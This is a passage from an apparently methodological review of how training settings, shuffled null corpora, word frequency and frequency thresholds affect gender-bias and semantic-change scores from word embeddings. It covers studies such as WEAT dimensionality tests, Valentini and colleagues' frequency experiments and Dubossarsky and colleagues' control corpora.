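If adding dimensions only shrank cosines, WEAT's effect size would stay constant. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, tested this on the English Wikipedia of November 2022. They trained word2vec and fastText models with 20, 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 dimensions and applied eight WEAT tests to each. Their word2vec models use continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), which predicts a word from the average of its context vectors. FastText also learns vectors for sequences of letters, so words with similar spellings tend to get similar vectors.

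The table gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each test's seven scores, and the correlation (r) between the score and the number of dimensions. The first three tests and the last use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes.

| WEAT test | word2vec mean | SD | r | fastText mean | SD | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.12 | 0.55 | −0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | −0.63 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.52 | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
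| European-American, African-American names | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.61 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Male, female names with career, family | 1.85 | 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.49 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Maths, arts with male, female terms | 1.40 | 0.49 | −0.62 | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.40 |
| Science, arts with male, female terms | 1.26 | 0.36 | −0.56 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Mental, physical disease with temporary, permanent | 1.55 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
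| Young, old people's names | −0.02 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Rai and Awekar say WEAT ranges from −1 to 1, but that cannot be right for these numbers because six of the eight word2vec means are above 1. The numbers are consistent with the WEAT effect size, which ranges from −2 to 2.

In word2vec, the career-family score barely changed, while the flowers-insects score varied widely. This is partly because the career-family score of 1.85 is close to the maximum of 2, where even a fairly large change in the vectors changes the score only slightly. For the test of young and old people's names, the mean score is almost zero and the SD is 0.39, so the score must have been positive at some dimensions and negative at others. A researcher who trained only one of those models could have reported a preference for either the young or the old.

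Rai and Awekar conclude that bias has no consistent relationship with dimension. That is true across the two methods, but six of the eight word2vec scores tended to fall as dimensions increased. This may be because the later, weaker directions add noise to every word, which raises the variation within each list without widening the gap between lists. With seven models per test, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only three of the sixteen correlations do. A strong correlation can also accompany a trivial change, as in the career-family test, where r is −0.84 and the SD is 0.04.

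The 1,000-dimensional model largely determines each correlation, because it is so far from the others that it accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in dimension. A straight line with the slope implied by the flowers-insects figures would fall by about 1.4 between 20 and 1,000 dimensions, but by only about 0.3 between 100 and 300, the range most historical studies use. A difference of 0.3 would still matter to a study that found a change of 0.2 between two decades. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, since Rai and Awekar trained only one model at each dimension.

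Their comparison of the language models BERT and ELMo cannot isolate the effect of dimension. The published versions they used range from a BERT with 128 dimensions to one with 1,024, but they also differ in number of layers, so any difference in bias could come from something other than dimension.

Changing the algorithm moved the scores more than changing the dimension did. The career-family test averaged 1.85 in word2vec and −0.49 in fastText, which reverses the stereotype on the same text. This strange result may reflect something specific to how Rai and Awekar trained fastText. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* compares GloVe, fastText and both versions of word2vec at a window of 10 and 200 dimensions, and finds gender bias in all four, so fastText does not generally remove or reverse gender associations. But *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), which applies WEAT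 to several embedding methods and types of text, also reports that the biases depend on the method. A study that tests several dimensions but only one algorithm may miss the larger source of variation.

### Context window

The largest experiment on window size measured similarity rather than bias. In *Word Embeddings*, a 2019 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2022, Spirling and Rodriguez trained GloVe on 1.4 million US Congressional Record speeches from 1991 to 2011, about 340 million words. They used windows of 1, 6, 12, 24 and 48 words and dimensions of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 450, and ran each combination ten times.

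To compare two models, they computed a query word's similarity to every other word in the vocabulary under each model, then correlated the two lists. They did this for 100 random words and ten political ones, such as *democracy*, *welfare* and *abortion*. The correlation was above 0.5 for every pair of the 25 combinations of settings. It was higher between models with the same window, and models with a window of 1 differed most from the rest. At 300 dimensions, the lists from windows of 6 and 48 correlated at 0.92 for the political words.

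Spirling and Rodriguez showed crowd workers a political word with two of its neighbours, one from a model with a 6-word window and one from a model with a 48-word window, and asked which fitted better. The workers preferred neither model overall. The experiment gave similar results for parliamentary speeches in Britain, Spain and Germany, although a window of 1 did comparatively well in German and in the much smaller corpus of State of the Union addresses. Spirling and Rodriguez recommend a window of 6 with 300 dimensions, and conclude that researchers can worry less about these choices.

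The finding may not carry over to word2vec, though Spirling and Rodriguez expected it to. With a window of 48, the nearest six words on each side supply 55 per cent of the total weight in GloVe but only 23 per cent in word2vec. Widening the window from 6 to 48 is therefore a much larger change in word2vec, and models trained with the two windows probably agree less than they do in GloVe.

The finding is also weaker evidence about bias than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. *She* and *he* have such similar contexts that their cosines with a word largely cancel out in a bias score. The small remainder can be unstable even when each cosine is stable. If the cosines all have the same spread, the correlation between the bias scores of two models is

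r(bias) = ( r(same) − r(cross) ) / ( 1 − r(within) )

Here r(same) is the correlation between the two models' cosines with the same pronoun. Within one model, r(within) is the correlation between the cosines with *she* and those with *he*. Across the models, r(cross) is the correlation between one model's cosines with *she* and the other's with *he*. Suppose r(same) is 0.92 and r(within) is 0.90. If changing the window shifts each word's cosines with *she* and *he* by the same amount, r(cross) is 0.82 and the bias scores correlate perfectly. If the two cosines shift independently, r(cross) is 0.90 and the bias scores correlate at 0.2. Real models should fall somewhere between these extremes, but the neighbour lists don't contain enough information to determine where.

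*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) comes closer to the question by computing gender bias directly from counts of how often a word occurs near male and female words, at several windows from 5 to 15. It points out that bias must disappear if the window is infinite and every word in it counts equally, because *doctor* and *nurse* would then each be paired with every *he* and *she* in the corpus. PMI would also be zero for every pair. A very wide window should therefore weaken bias scores, but this limit doesn't determine what happens between windows of 2 and 10 words. These count-based scores also don't capture the indirect similarity that embeddings measure.

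In SGNS, changing the window also changes the amount of training. Each pass through the text makes one set of updates for every word-context pair, so widening the window from 6 to 48 gives about seven times as many updates per pass. The wide-window model therefore trains longer if the number of passes is fixed, and keeping the number of updates fixed instead means fewer passes over the text.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) compares context windows of 5, 10, 20 and 50 words with whole documents of about 500 words. The SGNS models trained for 5 passes with the whole document as context but 200 passes with narrower windows, so comparing them mixes the effect of the window with that of training length. An experiment on bias could vary the number of passes separately to check whether the scores have stopped changing before comparing windows.

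### Why some studies find robust results

Freyaldenhoven's experiment also shows how much the effect of a training choice depends on the outcome measured. The corpus was 363 descriptions of US metropolitan areas, about 184,000 words in total, written by a language model. Freyaldenhoven averaged the word vectors in each description, grouped the areas by these averages, and tested how well the groups separated different patterns of employment, compared with random groups of the same sizes. With SGNS and CBOW, separation showed no clear trend as window size changed. With a method that directly factorises a table of co-occurrence ratios, separation fell from 21.8 times the random level when the window covered the whole document to 12.1 times when the window was 5. This is probably because the narrow window left too few word pairs to fill the table.

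Changing the dimension between 10 and 200 made little difference to the SGNS results. The CBOW results varied by a factor of two, but Freyaldenhoven attributes this to the grouping step, which had several almost equally good solutions and could switch between them even when the vectors were nearly the same. Bias studies have similar steps after training. For example, when a study picks the ten traits closest to *women*, a tiny change in cosine can replace one trait with another.

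In *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, Deng and Li (2026) found that results were even more stable across settings. They trained embeddings on posts from the Chinese fitness app Keep, placed each post on an axis between opposing sets of words, and compared the scores with human ratings of 518 posts. Scores from their main model, GloVe with 200 dimensions and a window of 15, had a rank correlation of 0.890 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.887 with word2vec, 0.881 with half the dimensions, and 0.889 with a window of 10. Training on a random half of the text lowered it the most, to 0.863.

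That is good evidence that their scores of posts do not depend on these particular choices, but Deng and Li made only small changes, one at a time. For example, windows of 10 and 15 are both wide. It is also unclear which ratings they used. They describe the score in this check as commitment to a goal, but their two sets of human ratings cover how specific a goal is and the writer's physical state. The number of posts matches the ratings of specificity.

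The measure also makes stable results more likely. A rank correlation compares only the order of scores, so it would not detect the shrinking that Mirzaev and colleagues found. Each score averages over the words of a post and uses an axis built from many words, which cancels some of the error in individual vectors. A bias score for *nurse*, by contrast, uses only one vector for *nurse* and often short lists of gender words. When Deng and Li removed up to three pairs of words from their axis for goal commitment, the estimated association between goal commitment and later exercise stayed between 0.067 and 0.072, compared with 0.069 for the full axis. Long word lists probably explain part of this stability.

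The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Broad patterns of similarity and agreement with raters persist under moderate changes in the settings. Raw bias levels change with the dimension, and individual WEAT scores can vary a lot across a wide range of dimensions. Rankings are less stable than the broad patterns but more stable than raw levels, and their stability depends on how far apart the ranked items are. None of these experiments directly tests whether a change in bias between two decades keeps its direction when the window changes, which researchers would need to know for most historical studies.

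The most stable window size can also depend on the amount of text. In the Congressional Record, wide windows gave more stable neighbours than narrow ones when the models had few dimensions. This advantage shrank as dimensions increased, and for random words it eventually reversed. In the State of the Union addresses, which contain only about 2 million words, the reversal came after 100 dimensions. No window size is the most stable for every number of dimensions and every corpus, so a setting that worked in 340 million words of speeches may be a poor choice for one year of a small newspaper.

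### Reporting results over a grid

Social scientists call this kind of check a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Researchers list the decisions they could have made differently, find defensible alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis with every remaining combination. If there are too many to run, they can run a random sample of them.

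Linde and colleagues applied the method to a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, including the keywords and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, but the 95 per cent interval included zero in some. The original estimate of 0.25 could not show that these choices affected the strength of the evidence but not the direction of the effect.

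A historical study of bias could use three window sizes, three vector lengths and two algorithms, for 18 combinations. For each combination, the researcher should compute the quantity that the conclusion depends on, such as the change in the bias of occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s. Raw cosines shrink as dimensions are added, so the researcher should divide this change by the spread of comparable scores in the same model before comparing the combinations.

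The clearest display is a specification curve, which plots the 18 results from smallest to largest and marks the settings of each one underneath. Readers can then see at once if, for example, all the negative results have a window of 2. That pattern would be a finding about the corpus, since narrow windows capture different relationships from wide ones, and averaging the 18 results would hide it. The report should also give the smallest and largest results and how many share the same sign. The ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest, which some researchers use to summarise the variation, is meaningless when a result is near zero, as many bias scores are.

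Seventeen positive results out of 18 are not independent confirmations, because every model was trained on the same text. The proportion also depends on which settings the researcher included. For example, adding window sizes of 9 and 11 to a grid that already has 10 would produce more agreement but hardly any new evidence. The share of positive results is therefore not the probability that the change is real.

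Each combination of settings needs several runs, or the curve will mix the effects of the settings with random variation. If single runs at the same settings have a standard deviation of 0.10, averages of ten runs still vary by about 0.03, so a gap of 0.03 between two windows could easily be due to chance. Training each of 18 combinations ten times produces 180 models per decade, or 1,800 for ten decades. The largest models of the Congressional Record took over three hours each on eight processor cores, so a full grid may be impractical for a large corpus. Linde and colleagues recommend running only the most important combinations in that case. They advise researchers to register the set in advance, because researchers can also steer the result by choosing which combinations to include.

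Selecting a model after seeing the bias results is riskier than selecting it beforehand. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* compares combinations of algorithm and bias measure by how closely they match American statistics on gender gaps, then uses the best match for all its other experiments. Some of that combination's advantage could be luck, so the match will tend to be weaker in new data. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) chooses its model before measuring bias, so the bias result cannot influence the choice. It compares dimensions of 100 and 300 and frequency thresholds of 20 and 100 by how much the 20 nearest neighbours of each word overlap across five runs, then tests how well the models handle misspelt words. But the most stable model can still give a different answer from the others, so a study should also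 report results from the rejected settings.

Failed combinations are also worth reporting. Linde and colleagues note that researchers often change a setting because a model would not train properly, then leave this out of the published paper. With embeddings, a combination can also fail because a high threshold removes words from a list in the smaller time slices. If the remaining words give a smooth trend, a reader who sees only the successful models cannot tell that the list changed.

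## Experiments on shuffled and resampled corpora

Retraining with different settings shows how much a score varies, but not how large it would be in text with no bias or semantic shift. To measure that, researchers build a null corpus. They rearrange or resample the text at random so that the effect cannot be present, keep everything else as close to the original as they can, and compute the score again. Any score they still get comes from the method or from chance.

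| Null corpus | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled across the whole text | All associations between words | How often each word occurs |
| Passages shuffled between decades | All differences between decades | Associations within each passage |
| Random samples from a single year | The passage of time | That year's associations |

Word shuffling is a suitable control for bias scores because *nurse* then occurs near *she* only as often as expected by chance. It removes too much information for semantic shift, where a control should randomize only the dates and preserve the words' meanings.

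### Gender bias in shuffled text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, trained SGNS and GloVe on the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words. They computed each word's bias score from eight female and eight male words. Frequent words had a male bias on average in both models, and rare words had a female bias in GloVe. This pattern could have come from Wikipedia's text, if its common words appear more often in passages about men.

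Researchers shuffled all the words in the corpus, retrained the models, and averaged the scores from five such shuffles. Frequent words still showed a male bias, which was large relative to the spread of the scores for words with about 10,000 occurrences or more. Only about 5 per cent of the vocabulary is that frequent, but in a corpus of this size that includes every word that occurs more than once per 170,000 words, and probably many of the occupations and traits that bias studies measure.

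The likely cause is that the male words are more frequent. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and *she* 3.5 million times. Embeddings encode a word's frequency as well as its meaning, so frequent words tend to end up near each other, and the frequent words in these lists are mostly male. The score also weights every word in a list equally, so *hers*, with 5,706 occurrences, counts as much as *she*.

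The SGNS formula does not predict any of this. In shuffled text, every pair occurs about as often as expected by chance, so PMI is close to zero and x should settle near −log k for every pair. All words could then have the same vector. (The exponent of 0.75 makes x depend on the context's frequency, but not on the word's.) But real models also fit random fluctuations in the counts, and frequent words get far more updates than rare ones. GloVe also leaves out pairs that never occur. Two rare words expected to co-occur 0.01 times by chance enter its table only if they co-occur at least once, which looks like a strong association.

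In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) tested whether other settings would remove the link between frequency and similarity. They trained models on shuffled Wikipedia with windows of 2, 5 and 10, with and without adding the context vectors to the word vectors. For SGNS and fastText they also varied the number of random contexts (1, 5 or 15) and the exponent (0.75 or 1). This gave 6 settings for GloVe and 36 each for SGNS and fastText, or 78 in total.

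For each setting, words were sorted into frequency bands, and the cosines of 500 random pairs were averaged for every combination of bands. Without a frequency effect, these averages would be about equal. They were clearly unequal in all 78 settings, and no single choice reliably made the differences in cosine larger or smaller. Picking another window therefore doesn't fix the problem. However, all the models had 300 dimensions and a threshold of 100 occurrences, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing either would help.

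The distortion is probably larger in shuffled text than in real text, because shuffling leaves little to learn except word frequency. Frequency was also prominent in the vectors trained on the original Wikipedia, but less so. Subtracting the bias score for shuffled text from the score for real text would therefore overcorrect.

### Making *he* rarer

Valentini and colleagues also changed word frequencies in real text. They deleted sentences containing *he* at random until *he* occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, which reduced *she* only from about 3.5 million occurrences to 3.3 million. The remaining sentences with *he* were a random sample of the originals, so the word's typical contexts stayed the same. They then measured the bias of 4,384 words, using only *she* and *he* as the gender words.

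GloVe changed the most. Frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words moved towards the other one. Once *he* was rare enough, *war*, *battle*, *new* and *art* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. In fastText, every frequency band moved towards *she*, until all words had a female bias. In SGNS, only frequent words changed much. Comparisons of *african* with *european* and *rich* with *poor* showed similar patterns.

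These cuts are extreme. The largest made *he* more than a thousand times rarer, and even the smallest reduced it from 3.4 occurrences per *she* to 0.3. Historical changes in pronoun use are probably much smaller and cause much less distortion, but historical studies often look for small trends. If *she* becomes more common relative to *he* over a century, frequent words could drift towards *she* in the models even if writers describe women and men exactly as before.

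Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing gender words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random until the two groups are balanced. Balanced lists are hard to find. Among the obvious pairs in the two lists of eight, only *girl* and *boy* are close, with 142,000 and 124,000 occurrences. Duplicating documents balances the counts but adds no new contexts, so it gives more weight to any peculiarities of the copied documents. Researchers can also compare target words of similar frequency. If *nurse* and another occupation are equally common, much of the distortion should affect both scores and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

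### A bias score from direct counts

Another option is to measure bias without embeddings. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, define the bias of a word x as the difference between its PMI with a list of female words, A, and its PMI with a list of male words, B:

Bias(x) = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log ( P(x | A) / P(x | B) )

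P(x | A) is the fraction of context words around female words that are x. The overall probability of x cancels because it appears in both PMI values, and dividing by each list's total removes the effect of one list's words being more frequent.

In the earlier example, *nurse* made up 80 of the 20,000 pairs with *she*, or 0.4 per cent. If *he* had 60,000 pairs and 60 of them were with *nurse*, the share for *nurse* would be 0.1 per cent. The bias would then be log 4, or 1.39, so *nurse* would be four times as likely to occur near *she* as near *he*. A difference between cosines can't be interpreted this directly. In the 2014 Wikipedia corpus, the score for *nurse* was 1.32, so it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones.

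The score also has an approximate standard error that depends only on how often x occurs near each list:

SE ≈ √( 1/count(x, A) + 1/count(x, B) )

With counts of 80 and 60, the standard error is 0.17, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 2.9 to 5.6. With a tenth of the text, the counts fall to 8 and 6, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 11.5. The formula assumes that co-occurrences are independent, but one long article about a nurse can supply dozens of them, so the true intervals should be wider.

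Valentini and colleagues compared the PMI-based test with a permutation test of SGNS scores for a list of occupations. Bias was significant for only two occupations in the permutation test but for most in the PMI-based test. The results differ partly because the tests treat different things as random. The permutation test reshuffles the gender words and has little power with only eight in each list. The PMI-based test treats the co-occurrences as a sample and the word lists as fixed, so it doesn't show whether other gender words would give the same result.

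On shuffled Wikipedia, the PMI-based score showed no clear trend with frequency, which is an advantage over SGNS and GloVe. However, it was noisy for rare words and leaned slightly male at every frequency. Zero counts probably explain part of this lean among rare words. Suppose a word is expected by chance to co-occur twice with the female words and six times with the male words. It will have no co-occurrences with the female words about 14 per cent of the time, but none with the male words only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The team used a constant of 0.01 to keep the score defined in such cases, so a word with a zero on the female side looks strongly male.

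The PMI-based score also measures only direct co-occurrence. If a newspaper rarely puts *nurse* near *she* but often near *Mrs* or *matron*, the score misses the association unless those words are on the list. An embedding can pick it up because *she*, *Mrs* and *matron* share contexts. Longer lists reduce this problem and also raise the counts. The two approaches often give similar results. The PMI-based score had a correlation of 0.69 with the share of women in American occupations, compared with 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. If SGNS and direct counts show opposite trends, researchers should check whether the pronouns' frequencies changed before interpreting either one.

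### Two proposed laws of semantic change

Null corpora have had their greatest influence on the study of semantic shift, through a dispute over two laws that Hamilton and colleagues proposed. According to the law of conformity, frequent words change more slowly than rare ones. According to the law of innovation, words with many senses change faster than equally frequent words with few. Together they take the form

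Δ(w) ∝ f(w)^a × d(w)^b

Here Δ is the cosine distance between the word's vectors in consecutive decades, f is its frequency and d is a score for its number of senses. If a were −0.5, a word 100 times as frequent as another would change a tenth as much per decade. Across six corpora in four languages, Hamilton and colleagues estimated a at between −1.24 and −0.30, and b at between 0.08 and 0.53. (They standardised the change scores first, so these values are not literal exponents.)

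The score for senses indirectly measures how many a word has, based on whether the words that occur near it also occur near each other. *Mail* and *letter* occur near *postage* and near each other, so *postage* counts as having one sense. By this measure, the English words with the most senses included *yet*, *always* and *even*, which appear in all kinds of sentences but are not especially ambiguous. The score also rises with frequency, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.8, so the second law depends on separating the two.

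Hamilton and colleagues knew that rare words have noisier vectors, so they analysed only words with more than 500 occurrences in both decades and chose SGNS over SVD for this part of the study. They also started each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. Because frequent words get more updates and can move further from that starting point, the researchers thought any remaining bias might even work against the law of conformity.

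### Real and shuffled decades

Dubossarsky and colleagues tested the laws in 2017 on English fiction from Google Books. They took 10 million five-word sequences from each year between 1900 and 1999 and grouped them by decade. Then they built PPMI tables, compressed them to 300 dimensions with SVD, aligned the decades, and measured the change in the 10,000 most frequent words. For the control, they shuffled the sequences at random among the decades, so that each group contained text from the whole century.

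As expected, measured change was lower on average in the shuffled control decades than in the real ones, varied less between words, and stayed level over time. The average was also well above zero, consistent with the derivation of sampling noise. But the correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was almost the same, at −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

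For a second control, the team drew 30 random samples of 10 million sequences from 1999 text and measured how much each word's vectors differed between samples. Word frequency correlated with this spurious change at −0.915 for raw counts, −0.295 for PPMI and −0.793 after SVD. SGNS results were similar to those after SVD.

They also fitted regressions like those of Hamilton and colleagues to both sets of decades. The table shows how much of the variance in measured change each model explained.

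| Vectors | Predictors | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI with SVD | Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| PPMI with SVD | Frequency and senses | 68% | 60% |
| PPMI only | Frequency | 8% | 0% |
| PPMI only | Frequency and senses | 9% | 4% |

Most of the apparent effect of frequency therefore also appears in shuffled text, where no word can have changed. The evidence for the law of innovation is weaker still, since adding the score for senses explains only one more percentage point in the real decades. In the PPMI-only model, the coefficient for senses is 0.49 in the real decades and −0.52 in the shuffled ones, while the coefficient for frequency goes from −0.69 to 0.53. Large swings like these are common when two predictors are so closely related, so I would not treat the sign changes as evidence for the law.

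Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a small role in semantic change. The gap between 67 and 56 per cent fits that reading, and so does the higher average change in the real decades, which suggests that the vectors detect some real difference. The team also retested their own law that words typical of their category change less, and found a much weaker effect than they had first reported.

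The two matching correlations are weaker evidence against the law of conformity than they seem. Because the analysis uses logarithms, multiplying every word's shift by 1.5 would leave the correlation unchanged, even though the added change would be greatest for rare words, as the law predicts. A more direct test would take words in narrow frequency bands, subtract the average shuffled shift from the average real shift, and check whether the remainder falls as frequency rises.

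### Replies and less noisy models

*Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) reports that the effects largely disappear or shrink considerably in the control conditions. The same year, Kutuzov and colleagues considered it an open question whether such laws of semantic change exist.

The most detailed reply is Rettenmeier's master's thesis, *Word Embeddings: Stability and Semantic Change* (2020). It compares the 20 decades of the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which is balanced by genre, with 20 random batches of the same texts. Rettenmeier trained 32 models on each decade and each batch, aligned them and averaged the vectors, which cancels much of the randomness of training. The table shows the share of the variance in measured change that word frequency explained.

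| Method | Models averaged | Real decades | Random batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1 | 30% | 7% |
| word2vec | 32 | 31% | 0% |
| GloVe | 1 | 61% | 45% |
| GloVe | 32 | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 1 | 20% | 11% |
| fastText | 32 | 35% | 8% |

Averaging weakened the effect of frequency in the random batches but not in the real decades. Rettenmeier concludes that the law of conformity holds, at least for American English between 1800 and 2000. The result is good evidence that training noise alone does not produce the relationship. It is less conclusive about sampling noise, because all 32 models for a decade used the same text in different orders. COHA also has more text for some decades than for others. If the random batches were of equal size, the real decades with the least text would have had more sampling noise than any batch, especially for rare words. The law of conformity probably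 describes a real effect, though its strength is still uncertain, and the law of innovation has no comparable support.

Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, reduced noise by training one model on all decades together. They tagged each target word with its decade, so that *computer* in the 1920s and *computer* in the 1960s became separate words. They left the context words untagged, so all the vectors share one space and need no alignment. For COHA from 1920 to 1970, they subtracted the average change in a shuffled corpus from the average change in the real one. The remainder was 0.033 for aligned SGNS and 0.059 for SGNS with tagged words. For PPMI, which needs no alignment, tagging raised the remainder only from 0.028 to 0.033. Alignment therefore seems to add a good deal of noise.

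The same study includes a control matched for frequency. The team divided a modern corpus at random into seven artificial periods and made 356 words gain a new sense by gradually adding sentences in which each one replaced another word. Another 356 words became more frequent at the same rate but kept their usual contexts. For a changed word, a method passed if the word's largest shift fell in one of the four steps with added sentences. For a stable word, it passed if the largest shift fell in the first or last step.

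Aligned SGNS classified only 37 per cent of the stable words correctly, barely above the 33 per cent expected from picking one of the six steps at random. With tagged words it reached 57 per cent. It did better on the changed words, with 86 per cent correct when the new sense was unrelated to the old one and 78 per cent when it was related, although guessing would give 67 per cent. A method can thus score well on words known to have changed and still wrongly detect change in words that only became more common.

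### Baselines for single words and unequal groups

A shuffled corpus gives a baseline for the whole vocabulary, but historians usually care about a particular word. In *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021) test each word separately. They use BERT, which gives every occurrence of a word its own vector, and average the word's vectors for each period. They then randomly reassign the occurrences to the two periods thousands of times and count how often the distance between the two averages is at least as large as in the real data.

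In posts from a forum for Liverpool football fans, *shovel* occurred 5 times in 2011–2013 and 35 times in 2017. The distance between its average contextual embeddings in the two periods was 0.104, and about 2.1 per cent of random reassignments of occurrences between the periods matched or exceeded it. That would count as significant if *shovel* were the only word tested, but after correction for testing 97 words, its p-value rose from 0.021 to 0.061. With static embeddings, each reassignment would require retraining. The test also treats occurrences as independent, so a joke repeated in one long thread could look like a change in meaning.

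Unequal sample sizes increase the measured distance between groups even without training noise. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, divided Twitter users into random groups and compared how the groups used the word *children*. The true difference was zero, but the measured distance was always positive, and it was larger when one group had 90 per cent of the users than when each had half. The noise in a difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. For 1,000 tweets, this sum is 0.0040 with an even split and 0.0111 with a 90–10 split, which is 2.8 times as large. Adding more tweets at the same splits reduces both sums but doesn't change their ratio.

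Their correction subtracts the estimated noise from the squared distance:

corrected distance² = Σ ( difference² − variance of the difference )

The correction takes the squared distance between two estimated vectors and subtracts the variance of their difference in each dimension. For the vectors (−0.1, 1.2) and (0, 1), the squared distance is 0.05. If the variance is 0.02 in each dimension, the corrected value is 0.01. The same reasoning justifies subtracting a shuffled baseline from a real shift, since the cosine distance between vectors of length one is half their squared distance. The variances are easy to estimate when each occurrence of a word has its own vector, but not when a decade has a single SGNS model.

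### Changes in topics, sources and pronoun counts

Shuffling passages removes every difference between decades, so a shift above the shuffled baseline can come from any of those differences. The shifts in *romance* and *special* that advertisements on book covers caused in Google Books would easily exceed the baseline. So would the shift caused by the *New York Times* style rule that confined *homosexual* to certain kinds of passage.

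PPMI had the weakest link with frequency in the one-year samples, but it did worst when Hamilton and colleagues checked the ten English words that had changed most according to each method. They judged only one of PPMI's ten to be a genuine semantic shift, compared with four for SVD and seven for SGNS. PPMI's list included *know*, *got* and *would*, which mostly reflected a changing mix of genres and styles.

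The size of the shuffled passages also affects the baseline. If a rare word's 500 occurrences in a decade come from ten novels, ten other novels from the same decade could give it a rather different vector. Shuffling five-word sequences spreads each novel across the whole century, so the baseline omits this chance variation and is too low. Shuffling whole books would preserve the variation. Shuffling books only within the same genre would also preserve each decade's mix of genres, so a shift that exceeded that baseline could not come from the mix alone.

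Short-lived topics need a different control. In *Room to Glo*, Shoemark, Liza and colleagues (2019) drew 66 random samples from a single month of tweets to imitate five and a half years without semantic change. They then inserted invented words. Some gained a lasting new sense, for example by replacing occurrences of *pudding* at a constant rate and of *neon* at a rising rate. Others only became more frequent, had a sense that surged briefly like a trending topic, or had a sense that returned every year, as one sense of *turkey* does around Thanksgiving. Methods that used the whole series separated lasting changes from the other patterns better than a comparison of the first and last months did. A historical study that compares only two decades cannot make that distinction.

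Testing whether a trend in bias is real requires another null corpus, made by shuffling the words within each decade. Shuffling passages between decades evens out word frequencies, including those of *he* and *she*. A trend caused entirely by *she* becoming more common would therefore disappear after shuffling and be mistaken for a real change in bias. Shuffling words within each decade keeps that decade's word counts and removes only the associations between words. If a trend remains in embeddings trained on this corpus, it comes from word frequency and is not evidence that attitudes toward women and men changed.

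## Frequency thresholds and text preparation

A shuffled corpus contains only the words left after text preparation, so researchers cannot use it to detect the effect of what they removed. A word below the frequency threshold gets no vector, so a study cannot measure bias towards a group whose words all fall below the threshold.

Some groups barely appear in a corpus even before a frequency threshold applies. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) studied Caribbean newspapers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The team's software identified about 601,000 people in the text but classified only 8,525 as non-white, and 1,548 of those as women. Tests of racial bias usually compare typical names, but these newspapers seldom named non-white people, and the team knew of no list of common non-white names from the period. They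 therefore compared Caribbean and African countries with European ones. The resulting scores describe how the newspapers wrote about places, which is only indirect evidence of how they wrote about people.

### Counts, rates and ranks

The minimum word frequency varies widely between studies. Todorov and Colavizza (2022), in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, use a threshold of 5, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) uses 10. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) uses 200, which left 197,549 words. Tsakalidis, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *DUKweb*, trained a model on each year of archived British websites and required 1,000 occurrences.

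These counts are hard to interpret without the size of the corpus. Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Marquez and Schlechtweg (2022), in *LSCDiscovery*, chose a threshold of 40 for their older Spanish corpus, then calculated 73 for the newer one to keep it in proportion to corpus size. Kaiser, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Pre- and Post-Processing on type-based Embeddings in Lexical Semantic Change*, used thresholds that mostly equal about 0.6 occurrences per million words. Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, used higher thresholds for larger corpora because the memory a PPMI table needs grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

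| Study | Corpus | Words of text | Minimum count | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | English, 1810–1860 | 6.48 million | 4 | 0.62 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | German, 1800–1899 | 66.9 million | 39 | 0.58 |
| Kaiser and colleagues | English web pages | 1.92 billion | 750 | 0.39 |
| Zamora-Reina and colleagues | Spanish, 1810–1906 | 13 million | 40 | 3.1 |
| Hellrich and colleagues | American English, 2000s | 28 million | 50 | 1.8 |
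| Hellrich and colleagues | English news | 550 million | 100 | 0.18 |

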